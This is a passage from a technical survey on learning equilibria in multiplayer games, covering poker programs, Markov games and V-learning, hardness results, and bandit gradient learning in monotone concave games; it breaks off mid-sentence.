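The best-known experiment on multiplayer game trees is Pluribus, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, described in *Science* in 2019. It first computed a strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, using a sampled form of counterfactual regret minimisation. During play, it improved this strategy by searching ahead from the current position. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the search modelled opponents as able to switch among only four strategies, which kept the calculation manageable. Pluribus was not a bandit learner, because it had the rules and could simulate any situation.

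In the main trial, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. These figures are adjusted using AIVAT, a method that subtracts estimates of the luck in the cards and in the program's own random choices. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so the adjusted score is the better measure, although it is less than two standard errors above zero. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that Pluribus made a net loss without the adjustment, but it misdescribes AIVAT as a measure of how closely the program followed its own ideal strategy.

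Newer results are less conclusive. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested a program called Solly at Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits. Against two elite human players at once, Solly's average score was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.15, which is compatible with no advantage. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested language models against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player hold'em, over 100 hands each. The small model Qwen3-1.7B finished 2.8 big blinds per hand ahead, and the far larger GPT-5 only 0.1 ahead. This ranking mostly reflects chance, because 100 hands are too few to compare poker skill reliably.

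Winning against people is also weak evidence that a program plays an equilibrium. The professionals could not beat Pluribus in the hands they played, but another strategy might. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against anyone if the players alternate seats, so closeness to equilibrium is a useful target. With six players, self-play of this kind guarantees at most that the joint record approaches a normal-form CCE, and the separate strategies a program takes from that record may not form a Nash equilibrium. Even a Nash equilibrium strategy could lose if two opponents deviated together.

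Direct measurements are scarce. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) scored several learning algorithms on hold'em decisions with three to six players, and the sampled form of counterfactual regret minimisation usually came closest to the reference strategy. That reference is a rule of thumb that treats a player's chances against each opponent as independent. A high score shows agreement with the rule, but nobody knows how far the rule is from an equilibrium.

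A more informative test would fix the strategies of five copies of a program and train a sixth player against them. The amount by which the sixth player outperformed the original strategy would be a lower bound on the program's distance from Nash equilibrium. Poker would still be a favourable case, because the rules forbid collusion and one player's winnings are the others' losses. In the dispute game, both partners could gain from an agreement, and a program's poker results are no evidence of whether it would find or keep one.

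## What changes when the players' actions alter a shared state?

In many repeated interactions, different histories lead to the same situation, whereas in a game tree every sequence of moves leads to a new one. For example, two crews that fish the same lake need to know how many fish are left, but not which crew caught the others. Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as "stochastic games", model such a shared state.

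An episodic Markov game has $n$ players, $S$ states and $H$ steps. At each step $h$, all players see the current state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Player $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the next state follows a distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$, where $a$ is the action profile of all players. After $H$ steps, a new episode begins. Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. Total payoffs lie between 0 and $H$, and errors $\varepsilon$ are measured on this scale. $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has.

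In a discounted Markov game, play never ends, and the reward at step $h$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{h-1}$ for some discount factor $\gamma<1$.

A player's policy can depend on everything the player has seen so far in the episode. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy depends only on the state. Nash equilibria and CCEs are defined as in one-shot games, with policies in place of actions. A player may deviate to any policy, including a non-Markov one.

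We could draw a Markov game as a tree, but the tree would be huge. With ten states, ten steps and two players with five actions each, up to $250^9\approx4\times10^{21}$ histories can precede the last move, even though there are only 100 state-step pairs.

Suppose that fishing lightly in a full lake earns a boat 0.4 and fishing heavily earns 0.6, while a depleted lake yields 0.1 either way. The lake starts full and stays full only if both boats fish lightly. With two steps per episode, we can solve the game backwards. At the second step there is no future to protect, so both boats fish heavily and earn 0.6 from a full lake or 0.1 from a depleted one. Adding these values to the first step's rewards gives an ordinary payoff table:

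| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| **Heavy** | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 |

Both boats fishing lightly is an equilibrium, and so is both fishing heavily. Someone who knows the rules can find a CCE of any episodic Markov game the same way, by starting at the last step and working backward, solving a one-shot game for each state.

### Why other learners make the environment unstable

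Most reinforcement learning methods for a single decision-maker assume that an action in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each next state. In a Markov game, those chances depend on the other players' current policies. If the other boat fishes lightly with probability 0.9, fishing lightly leaves the lake full 90% of the time and earns an average total of 0.95. If the other boat learns to fish heavily and that probability falls to 0.1, the same action leaves the lake full only 10% of the time and earns an average total of 0.55. The first boat's earlier experience is then out of date, even though the lake still responds to the two boats' combined actions as it did before.

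Adversarial bandit algorithms such as Exp3 can cope with changing payoffs, but a player who treated each complete Markov policy as an action would have up to $A^{HS}$ actions. Running a separate learner at each state avoids this, but to compare its play with a fixed policy, the player must then weight each state by how often that policy would have reached it. These weights are unknown and change as the others learn, which Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) identify as a central obstacle in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. For example, a boat that had always fished lightly would have found a full lake at the second step in 90% of the early episodes but only 10% of the later ones.

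One solution is to let only one player learn at a time. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) do this in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* for Markov potential games, which have a potential $\Phi$ over policies instead of actions. In each round, each player in turn looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs fixed, and then the player with the largest gain switches. If $\Phi$ varies by at most $\Phi_{\max}$, this stops at an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ rounds. The number of episodes grows with the sum of the players' action counts and like $1/\varepsilon^3$.

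In other games, a central program can treat the action profile as one action of a single decision-maker. The transition probabilities are then fixed, so the program can estimate them. But $n$ players with $A$ actions each have $A^n$ profiles, and an earlier method of this kind, by Qinghua Liu and colleagues, needs about $H^4S^2A^n/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Finding a Nash equilibrium requires a number of episodes exponential in $n$ in the worst case, because this is already true of one-shot games, which are Markov games with a single state and a single step.

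### V-learning

V-learning can learn a CCE or CE without exponentially many samples. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu developed it for two-player zero-sum games, and three groups, including Song and colleagues, independently extended it to general-sum games. Each player keeps a bandit learner and an estimated value $V_h(s)$ for every state and step. The estimates start at the highest possible payoff. When play reaches state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, the player does the following:

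1. It draws an action from the local learner's mixed strategy, receives a reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$.
2. It treats $r+V_{h+1}(s')$ as the payoff of that action. It converts this to a loss between 0 and 1, divides by slightly more than the action's probability, as in Exp3-IX, and updates the local learner.
3. It updates its estimate of the state's value by
$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+b_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
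where the bonus $b_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$.

The bonus keeps the estimates too high, so players will return to the states they overestimate and correct the estimates. A player who underestimated a state might avoid it and never discover the mistake.

The weights $\alpha_t$ favour recent visits because early payoffs rely on poor estimates of later values. On its first trip, a boat that fishes lightly and leaves the lake full counts the second step as worth 1, the most it could earn there. The first step therefore appears to be worth 1.4, a loss of 0.3 after rescaling. Once the boat has learned that a full lake is worth 0.6, the same first step counts as 1.0, a loss of 0.5. With ten steps per episode, the first half of the visits to a much-visited state carry about 0.05% of the weight in its estimated value.

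The number of players has almost no effect on the cost, because each player estimates one value per state and step instead of one for every action profile. Although Song and colleagues' version lets players see one another's actions, its updates use only the player's own action and reward and the next state. With high probability, it learns an $\varepsilon$-CCE in about

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

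episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Take ten players with five actions each, 100 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the largest possible payoff. If we also ignore constants, this is 50 million episodes, compared with about $10^{15}$ for the method that learns about whole action profiles.

For a correlated equilibrium (CE), each local learner must have low swap regret. Song and colleagues adapt Ito's method and need about $H^6SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Chi Jin and colleagues reduce this by a factor of $H$ with a slightly different swap-regret learner. In this kind of CE, players receive the advice for a state only when they reach it, and they keep receiving advice after disobeying it.

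### The policy that V-learning outputs

To play the equilibrium, the players replay parts of their own history, following what Song and colleagues call a certified policy. The equilibrium is neither their final policy nor a simple average of their past policies.

1. They pick one past episode $k$ uniformly at random.
2. On reaching state $s$ at step $h$, they draw one of the visits to $s$ at that step before episode $k$. Each visit's probability is its weight in the value estimate at the time.
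3. Every player uses the mixed strategy that it used on that visit.
4. They replace $k$ with the episode of that visit and go on to the next step.

This works because the value estimates average over the same visits, with the same weights, as the replay. An estimate made in episode $k$ combines the rewards from earlier visits with the next-step estimates at the time of those visits, and the replay reproduces this chain. Each local learner's low regret then limits how much a player could gain by deviating at that state, and these gains add up over the $H$ steps.

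All players must make the same random draws, so they need a shared source of randomness after learning, although not during it. The resulting policy is also not Markov, because the players' actions in a state depend on $k$, which depends on the path they took there. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a decentralised algorithm by Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang can learn a Markov CCE in polynomial time. But Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that this algorithm needs shared random bits during learning too.

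### Stationary equilibria

Players in a discounted game might prefer a stationary policy, which doesn't require them to track the time step or remember past episodes. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding even a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard with two players and $\gamma=1/2$.

The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts in each state. A stationary referee makes a fresh draw at every step, so the acting player's action cannot be correlated with any other player's. Every stationary CCE of such a game is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang prove that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in turn-based games.

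This hardness holds at some fixed accuracy for "perfect" equilibria, where no player can gain by deviating from any starting state. For equilibria that consider only the actual starting state, the original proof needed either an error that shrinks like $1/S$ or the PCP for PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but still treats it as a hypothesis. If the conjecture holds, the problem is hard at a fixed accuracy for these equilibria too.

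Finding an equilibrium is also hard when players act at the same time, even though a referee can then correlate their actions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete in such games when one of two players controls all the transitions, even if both have only two actions in each state.

Policies that depend on the step number avoid the difficulty. With $\gamma=1/2$, all rewards after the eighth step are together worth less than 0.01, so players can ignore them and work backwards from the eighth step to the first. A stationary policy cannot be built this way, because the value of a state depends on what the same policy will do when play returns there.

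### Can everyone have low regret while learning?

V-learning leaves open whether the policies that players use during learning have low regret. If they did, the players would need no replay or shared randomness. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) prove in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can produce such low-regret policies.

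The argument concerns sparse CCEs, which are mixtures of a small number of product policies (policies in which the players randomise independently). If independent learners all have low regret over $T$ episodes, the average of their $T$ policy profiles is a CCE that mixes only $T$ product policies. So if no efficient algorithm can find such a mixture, no efficient learning rule can give every player low regret in polynomially many episodes. The hardness of finding a sparse CCE applies to centralised algorithms too, so the proof does not have to consider how the players learn.

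To show that finding a sparse CCE is hard, Foster and colleagues take any two-player one-shot game and repeat it $H$ times within an episode, using the state to record recent actions. Suppose a mixture of $T$ product Markov policies is a CCE. In each episode, the players draw one of the $T$ policies at random and follow it. A player who wants to deviate does not know which policy the opponent is following, but can infer it from the opponent's moves by starting with a weight of $1/T$ on each policy and updating the weights by Bayes' rule.

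The deviator always gives the opponent's sequence of moves at least $1/T$ times the probability that the true policy gives it. The deviator's total prediction error, measured by relative entropy, is therefore at most $\ln T$ over the whole episode. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error in its predicted probabilities is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2H}} .$$

With a million policies in the mixture and 10,000 repetitions, the deviator's average error in predicting the opponent is at most about 0.026. After a short time, the deviator can therefore play an almost best reply in each repetition. Since the mixture is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), deviating in this way must gain very little, so in some repetition the players' strategies must already be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A program can find these strategies by checking every policy at every state and step.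 An efficient algorithm for sparse CCEs would therefore also find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which is impossible unless P = PPAD.

The proof has to change if the $T$ policies can depend on the history, because a player's opponent could then punish a deviation later in the episode. Foster and colleagues add a third player, the "kibitzer", who advises one of the other two to switch to a particular action. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would have gained by switching, and the player loses the same amount. Punishment does not work against the kibitzer, since it can always avoid a loss by recommending a best reply. This proves hardness for three players, assuming that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one. It is not known whether the result holds for two players with history-dependent policies.

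When the game is not known in advance, there are also $n$-player games in which any method needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries to find a sequence of product policies with low regret for every player, unless the sequence is exponentially long. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption. In one-shot games, by contrast, the number of rounds that bandit learners need to reach a CCE grows only logarithmically with $n$.

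V-learning does not contradict these theorems because its output is far from sparse. Foster and colleagues show how to write the policy learned from $K$ episodes as a mixture of up to $K^{KHS+1}$ product policies. For 100 episodes with two states and two steps, this limit is $10^{802}$. Players who share random bits can also have low regret, of order $T^{2/3}$, by running V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes and playing its output in the rest.

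Another way around the theorems is to compare players only with fixed Markov policies, but this can hide large gains. In an example adapted from Foster and colleagues, the opponent plays action 1 at both steps in half the episodes and action 2 at both steps in the rest. The learner earns 1/2 at the first step if the opponent plays 1, and another 1/2 at the second step for matching the opponent. The state never changes, so every Markov policy earns 1/2 on average. A learner who remembers its first reward knows what the opponent will play next and earns 3/4 on average.

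### Learning slowly without coordination

The theorems rule out only efficient learning. Yorulmaz and colleagues give a learning rule that needs no shared randomness. Under it, the players' own policies have low regret against every policy, including those that use the history. The rule runs an optimistic learner at each state, with lower learning rates at earlier steps, so the chances of reaching later states change slowly enough for the learners there to adapt.

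With full-information feedback, the record of play after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each is a CCE up to an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. This is $T^{-3/4}$ for one step, but with ten steps, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 21 billion times as many episodes. Players who see only their own path through each episode can also reach a CCE if exploration gives every state a minimum chance of being reached. They hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes and average their payoffs, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by a polynomial factor.

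In a discounted game, only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps matter, so the bound is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Even so, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the players have to consider 51 steps, and the guarantee requires more than $10^{66}$ episodes.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, assuming ETH for PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can find sparse CCEs of discounted games to inverse-polynomial accuracy. They state the hypothesis in its strict form, without the tilde, which the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute because an End of the Line problem can be written as a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to that of its circuits. But the proof uses the hypothesis only to obtain Rubinstein's lower bound for approximate Nash equilibria, which also follows from the weaker form, so the result still holds under the weaker form.

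### Faster rates and stricter equilibria

Convergence can be much faster when players have more information and the output policy is replayed. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduces the error of a CCE to order $\log^2A\,\log T/T$, where the best previous bound fell like $\log^5T/T$. At each state, a player runs an optimistic learner that slows down when its regret is very negative.

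This method requires full information about every state, even those not reached during play. A player must know the expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its actions, given the others' current strategies. A bandit learner must estimate these quantities from experience and still needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case.

All these results concern equilibria in which players do not see the referee's whole plan in advance. In a normal-form CE, players see the plan before the game starts, and solving the game backwards can then fail. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game like Alice and Bob's dinner. Alice can stay at home and earn 1.25. If she goes out, the referee tosses a coin to send both of them to the Italian restaurant, where she earns 2, or to the Thai one, where she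 earns 1. Going out earns her 1.5 on average, which is more than 1.25, so she goes out in the solution found by backward induction. But if she has already seen that the plan is to go to the Thai restaurant, she does better by staying at home.

The remedy is a constant-expectation CE at each state, in which a player who obeys gets the same expected payoff whatever the recommendation. The referee draws the recommendations for different states independently. Seeing the whole plan then doesn't help a player decide which states to avoid. For example, if the referee always sends Alice and Bob to the Italian restaurant, going out is worth 2 to Alice and she has no reason to stay at home.

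To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs for each player and solves a linear program for each combination. With a grid spacing of 0.01 on payoffs between 0 and 1, there are about 10,000 combinations for two players and about $10^{20}$ for ten. The running time is $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the input. For a fixed number of players, this is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$.

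Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if recommendations must be independent across states, the problem is PPAD-hard with many players, even with only two steps, and with three players if the error must be exponentially small. Their algorithm is centralised and requires all the rewards and transition probabilities as input, so the result does not show that separate learners could reach a normal-form CE. The algorithm also relies on every player seeing the state. In a game tree with hidden information, what a player should do later can depend on what earlier moves revealed, so the algorithm cannot solve the later parts of the game separately.

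## What happens when actions are continuous?

A firm setting its output or a bidder choosing a bid has a continuum of actions. It cannot try them all, but nearby actions usually earn similar payoffs, so it can learn by making small changes to its action. Whether such learning leads to a Nash equilibrium depends on how the players' payoff gradients relate to one another.

In a concave game, each player $i$ chooses a point $x_i$ from a closed and bounded convex set, and its payoff $u_i$ is concave in $x_i$ whatever the others choose. J. B. Rosen introduced these games in 1965. If the payoffs are continuous, a concave game always has a Nash equilibrium in which each player plays a single point. Any finite game becomes a concave game when players choose mixed strategies, because each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities.

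Let $v_i(x)$ be the gradient of player $i$'s payoff with respect to its own action. The game is monotone if every two profiles $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

$$\sum_i\langle v_i(x')-v_i(x),\,x'_i-x_i\rangle\le 0 .$$

The game is strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever $x\ne x'$, and strongly monotone if the sum is at most $-\beta\|x'-x\|^2$ for some $\beta>0$. With one player, monotonicity is concavity. With several, it means that when everyone moves from $x$ to $x'$, their incentives to keep going in the same direction weaken on balance. Rosen proved that a strictly monotone game has only one Nash equilibrium. Some papers use "monotone" for the strict version.

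In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much of the same good to produce. Suppose they have no costs, each can produce between 0 and 6 units, and the price is $12-q_1-q_2$. Firm 1 earns $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$, so the gradients are

$$v_1=12-2q_1-q_2,\qquad v_2=12-q_1-2q_2 .$$

Both are zero only at $q_1=q_2=4$, where the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. The matrix of the gradients' derivatives is

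$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the quantities change by $a$ and $b$, the sum in the definition is $-2a^2-2ab-2b^2=-(a^2+b^2)-(a+b)^2$. This is at most $-(a^2+b^2)$, so the game is strongly monotone with $\beta=1$.

Chicken is not monotone. If the drivers dare with probabilities $x$ and $y$, their gradients are $1-3y$ and $1-3x$. Suppose $x$ rises by $h$ and $y$ falls by $h$. Multiplying each driver's change in probability by the change in their gradient and adding the results gives $6h^2$, which is positive because each driver's move encourages the other to go further. Two-player zero-sum games are a boundary case of monotonicity. If the players earn $xy$ and $-xy$, their gradients are $y$ and $-x$, and the same sum is always zero, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone.

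### A gradient from a single payoff

Firms that knew their gradients could move a little way uphill after each round. A bandit firm sees only its profit and has to estimate the gradient from it. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, do this with a method first developed for a single learner. Each player keeps a pivot $x_i$ and experiments around it. It draws a direction $z_i$ uniformly from the unit sphere in its $d_i$ dimensions, plays $x_i+\delta z_i$, receives a payoff $\hat u_i$, and computes

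$$\hat v_i=\frac{d_i}{\delta}\,\hat u_i\,z_i .$$

For small $\delta$, the payoff is approximately

$$\hat u_i\approx u_i(x)+\delta\,\langle v_i(x),z_i\rangle+\delta\cdot(\text{effect of the others' experiments}).$$

We multiply this by $z_i$ and take the average. The first term vanishes because $z_i$ is zero on average, and the last vanishes because the players draw their directions independently. The middle term becomes $\delta v_i(x)/d_i$, since projecting the gradient onto a random direction gives, on average, $1/d_i$ of the gradient. Multiplying by $d_i/\delta$ gives $v_i(x)$.

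If the gradients change at a bounded rate, the approximation biases the estimate by at most order $\delta$. Players near the edge of their action sets must also shift their pivots inwards to keep their experiments within the set, which adds another error of order $\delta$. The estimate has length $d_i|\hat u_i|/\delta$, so its variance can be of order $d_i^2/\delta^2$. A smaller $\delta$ therefore reduces the bias but increases the variance.

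In one dimension, the unit sphere has only two points, so each firm tosses a coin. Suppose both pivots are at 3 and $\delta=0.5$. Firm 1 then faces four equally likely outcomes:

| Firm 1 plays | Firm 2 plays | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 21 | 42 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 15 | −30 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | −35 |

The estimates average 3, which is the true gradient, $12-6-3$. They are unbiased because the payoffs are quadratic. Their standard deviation is about 36, twelve times the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the first outcome moves firm 1's pivot to 3.35 and the last moves it to 2.65. On average, it moves only to 3.03.

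Firm 1 could estimate its gradient much more accurately by comparing its payoffs from two quantities if the rival's output stayed fixed. Against a rival producing 3, firm 1 would earn 19.25 by producing 3.5 and 16.25 by producing 2.5, and the difference gives a gradient of exactly 3. But if the rival also lowers its output from 3.5 to 2.5 between the two trials, firm 1 earns 17.5 both times and concludes that the gradient is zero. Bravo and colleagues estimate the gradient from a single payoff so that the players do not have to coordinate their experiments.

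Firm 1 could also subtract a typical profit, here 18, before multiplying. This would leave the average unchanged and cut the standard deviation to about 3. But if profits were noisy, the resulting noise in the estimate would still grow like $1/\delta$.

### How the size of the experiments sets the rate

Bravo and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes and experiment sizes, such as $1/t$ and $t^{-1/3}$, the players' actions, including their experiments, converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in every strictly monotone game. They also prove a convergence rate for strongly monotone games.

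In a strongly monotone game, each gradient step pulls the pivots towards the equilibrium, and the noise pushes them around. With step sizes proportional to $1/(\beta t)$, noise of variance $d^2/\delta^2$ leaves an expected squared distance of order $d^2/(\beta^2\delta^2t)$, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions. The proof by Bravo and colleagues adds an error of order $\delta$ for the bias. Ignoring everything except $t$ and $\delta$, the sum is

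$$\frac1{\delta^2t}+\delta .$$

The best choice is $\delta=t^{-1/3}$, which gives an expected squared distance of order $t^{-1/3}$. Players with noisy but unbiased gradients would achieve $1/t$.

The same algorithm converges faster than this proof shows. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, treat it as ordinary noisy gradient ascent in a slightly different game, in which every payoff is averaged over the experiments. The equilibrium of that game is within order $\delta$ of the original one, so the bias adds only order $\delta^2$ to the squared distance. The best choice is then $\delta=t^{-1/4}$, which gives a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. The proof needs the extra assumption that the derivatives of the gradients also change at a bounded rate, which ensures that the averaged game is still strongly monotone when the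 experiments are small.

*Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) achieves an expected squared distance from the equilibrium of order $d/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, without this assumption. Each player adapts the shape of its experiments to the action set, making smaller moves towards an edge when it is close to one. The method also has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ when a player faces an arbitrary sequence of smooth, strongly concave payoff functions. Both rates are optimal up to logarithms, because Ohad Shamir proved in 2013 that even a single player with noisy payoffs cannot do better.

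In the duopoly, profits near the equilibrium are about 16, so each estimate is about $\pm16/\delta$. If we ignore the limits on output and use step sizes of $1/t$, the pivots' expected squared distance from the equilibrium is about $307/(\delta^2t)$, and the experiments add $2\delta^2$. The best $\delta$ makes the total about $50/\sqrt t$, so reaching 0.1 takes about 250,000 rounds. The explicit bound of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues for the same target is about 33 billion rounds.

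The constants can be much worse when strong monotonicity is weak. In a Kelly auction, bidders share a resource in proportion to their bids. For ten bidders with budgets of 1, one unit of the resource, an entry barrier of 1 and equal valuations of 1, the formula of Lin and colleagues guarantees only $\beta=1/1{,}331$. The explicit bound of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues grows like $1/\beta^4$, so this value of $\beta$ makes it about three trillion times larger than $\beta=1$ would.

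Players also have to know something about $\beta$ to choose their step sizes, and $\beta$ depends on everyone's payoffs. In their Cournot example, Lin and colleagues say the firms don't know the slope of the demand curve, but $\beta$ is that slope, and the algorithm takes it as an input. As with Toonsi and Shamma's rules, someone therefore has to know enough about the game to set these methods up.

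In their Cournot simulations, Lin and colleagues compared their method with that of Bravo and colleagues. After 1,000 rounds, the new method was closer to equilibrium on average in seven of the eight settings with lower demand, but farther from it in all eight with higher demand. The improved analysis of the older method makes this mixed result less surprising, since the two methods may not differ much in the rates they can achieve.

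### Games that are only monotone

Without strong monotonicity, simple gradient ascent can move away from equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and earns $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. A step of size $\gamma$ takes $(x,y)$ to $(x+\gamma y,\,y-\gamma x)$. This multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $1+\gamma^2$, so play spirals outwards until it reaches the edge of the action set.

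One remedy, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* explains, is to subtract a small penalty $\frac\tau2\|x_i\|^2$ from each player's payoff, which makes the game strongly monotone. As with the modified games Cai and colleagues used for finite zero-sum games, the penalty has to shrink over time, which weakens the pull towards equilibrium. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) proved that players' actions can converge to a Nash equilibrium under bandit feedback without strict monotonicity.

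Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, give a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ in expectation, but it depends on an unusual measure of error. Their players minimise costs $c_i$. The analysis uses a convex function $p$ such that $c_i-\kappa p$ is still convex in the player's own action for some $\kappa>0$. It measures the distance from the equilibrium $x^*$ by the Bregman divergence

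$$D_p(x^*,x)=p(x^*)-p(x)-\langle\nabla p(x),x^*-x\rangle,$$

which is the gap between $p$ and its tangent at $x$. If $p$ is flat or linear in some direction, errors in that direction do not count. For the cost $x^2$, Dong and colleagues suggest $p(x)=x$, but then $D_p$ is zero for every pair of points and the bound gives no information. Choosing $p(x)=x^2$ would avoid this.

The bound also refers to a single equilibrium $x^*$, but a monotone game may have many. If two players both have the cost function $(x+y)^2$, every pair with $y=-x$ is an equilibrium, and the players' actions cannot approach all of these pairs at once. The theorem therefore needs a further condition that picks one out. For linear costs, where no useful $p$ exists, Dong and colleagues modify the algorithm and get a rate of $T^{-1/6}$. According to Maiti and colleagues, this result shows only that the players' expected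 strategies approach equilibrium, so the strategies in any single run may remain far from it.

| Result | Kind of game | Error measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo and colleagues | Strongly monotone | Expected squared distance | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Drusvyatskiy and colleagues | Strongly monotone, with smoother gradients | Expected squared distance | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Lin and colleagues | Strongly monotone | Expected squared distance | $T^{-1/2}$ |
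| Dong and colleagues | Monotone, with curved costs | Expected divergence $D_p$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Maiti and colleagues | Zero-sum, linear in each player's point | Gain from deviating, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ |

The exponents are not directly comparable, because the gain from deviating and the distance to equilibrium can shrink at different rates. In the duopoly, if the firms are at $4+a$ and $4+b$, firm 1 can gain $(a+b/2)^2$ by deviating. This gain is of the same order as the squared distance, so it falls like $T^{-1/2}$. If an equilibrium lies on the edge of the action set, the gain can instead be proportional to the distance, which falls only like $T^{-1/4}$.

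Lower bounds for finite zero-sum games also apply to monotone games with noisy payoffs, because a mixed strategy is a point in a continuous set and the payoff from an action drawn from it is a noisy observation of its expected payoff. No method can therefore guarantee a gap below order $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability in all monotone games, and *The Harder Path* shows that the same limit applies to the root-mean-square gap. Whether bandit players can match this rate in every general-sum monotone game, with error measured as the gain from deviating, is an open question. The result of Maiti and colleagues covers only zero-sum games with exact payoffs.

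### Concave games without monotonicity

In any concave game, players with low external regret still reach a CCE on average. Regret now compares a player's payoff with that of the best fixed point in their action set. Gradient ascent with the one-point estimate has regret of order $d\sqrt T/\delta$ from the noise and order $\delta T$ from the experiments. With $\delta$ of order $T^{-1/4}$, both terms grow as $T^{3/4}$, so reducing average regret to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. Lin and colleagues describe more complicated methods from 2016 and 2017 whose regret is $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in $d$, which reduces the number of rounds to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. As in finite games, such bounds must hold with high probability when players react to one another.

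Play can still cycle. Shapley's game becomes a concave game when we treat each mixed strategy as a single action, and play still cycles in it. Correlated equilibria would protect against more deviations but can be as hard to compute as Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient learning rule for sets of deviations that a moderate number of parameters can describe. The rule works in every concave game but requires full information.

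### When payoffs are not concave

Without concavity, there may be no Nash equilibrium in which each player plays a single point. Suppose two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and the first earns $(x-y)^2$ while the second earns $-(x-y)^2$. The second player always wants to match the first, and the first then wants to move away. If the players can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which the first plays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second plays 1/2. In larger games, an equilibrium may require mixing over infinitely many points, which is a problem when, for example, an action is a whole set of neural-network weights.

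A common fallback is a first-order Nash equilibrium, where no player's payoff has a positive slope in any direction in which that player can move. If actions range from 0 to 1, each player's gradient must be at most zero at 0, at least zero at 1, and exactly zero in between. Such equilibria always exist if the gradients are continuous, but a player can have the lowest possible payoff at one. In the example above, both gradients equal $2(x-y)$, so every profile with $x=y$ is a first-order equilibrium. The first player's payoff is lowest at these profiles, and any move would raise it, but only in proportion to the square of the distance moved. Some papers call first-order equilibria local Nash equilibria, although small deviations can be profitable.

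Another approach is to consider only small deviations from the joint record of play. Suppose that, instead of $x_i^t$, a player had always moved a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards some fixed point $w$. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ and the action set has diameter $B$, the player's average gain would have been at most

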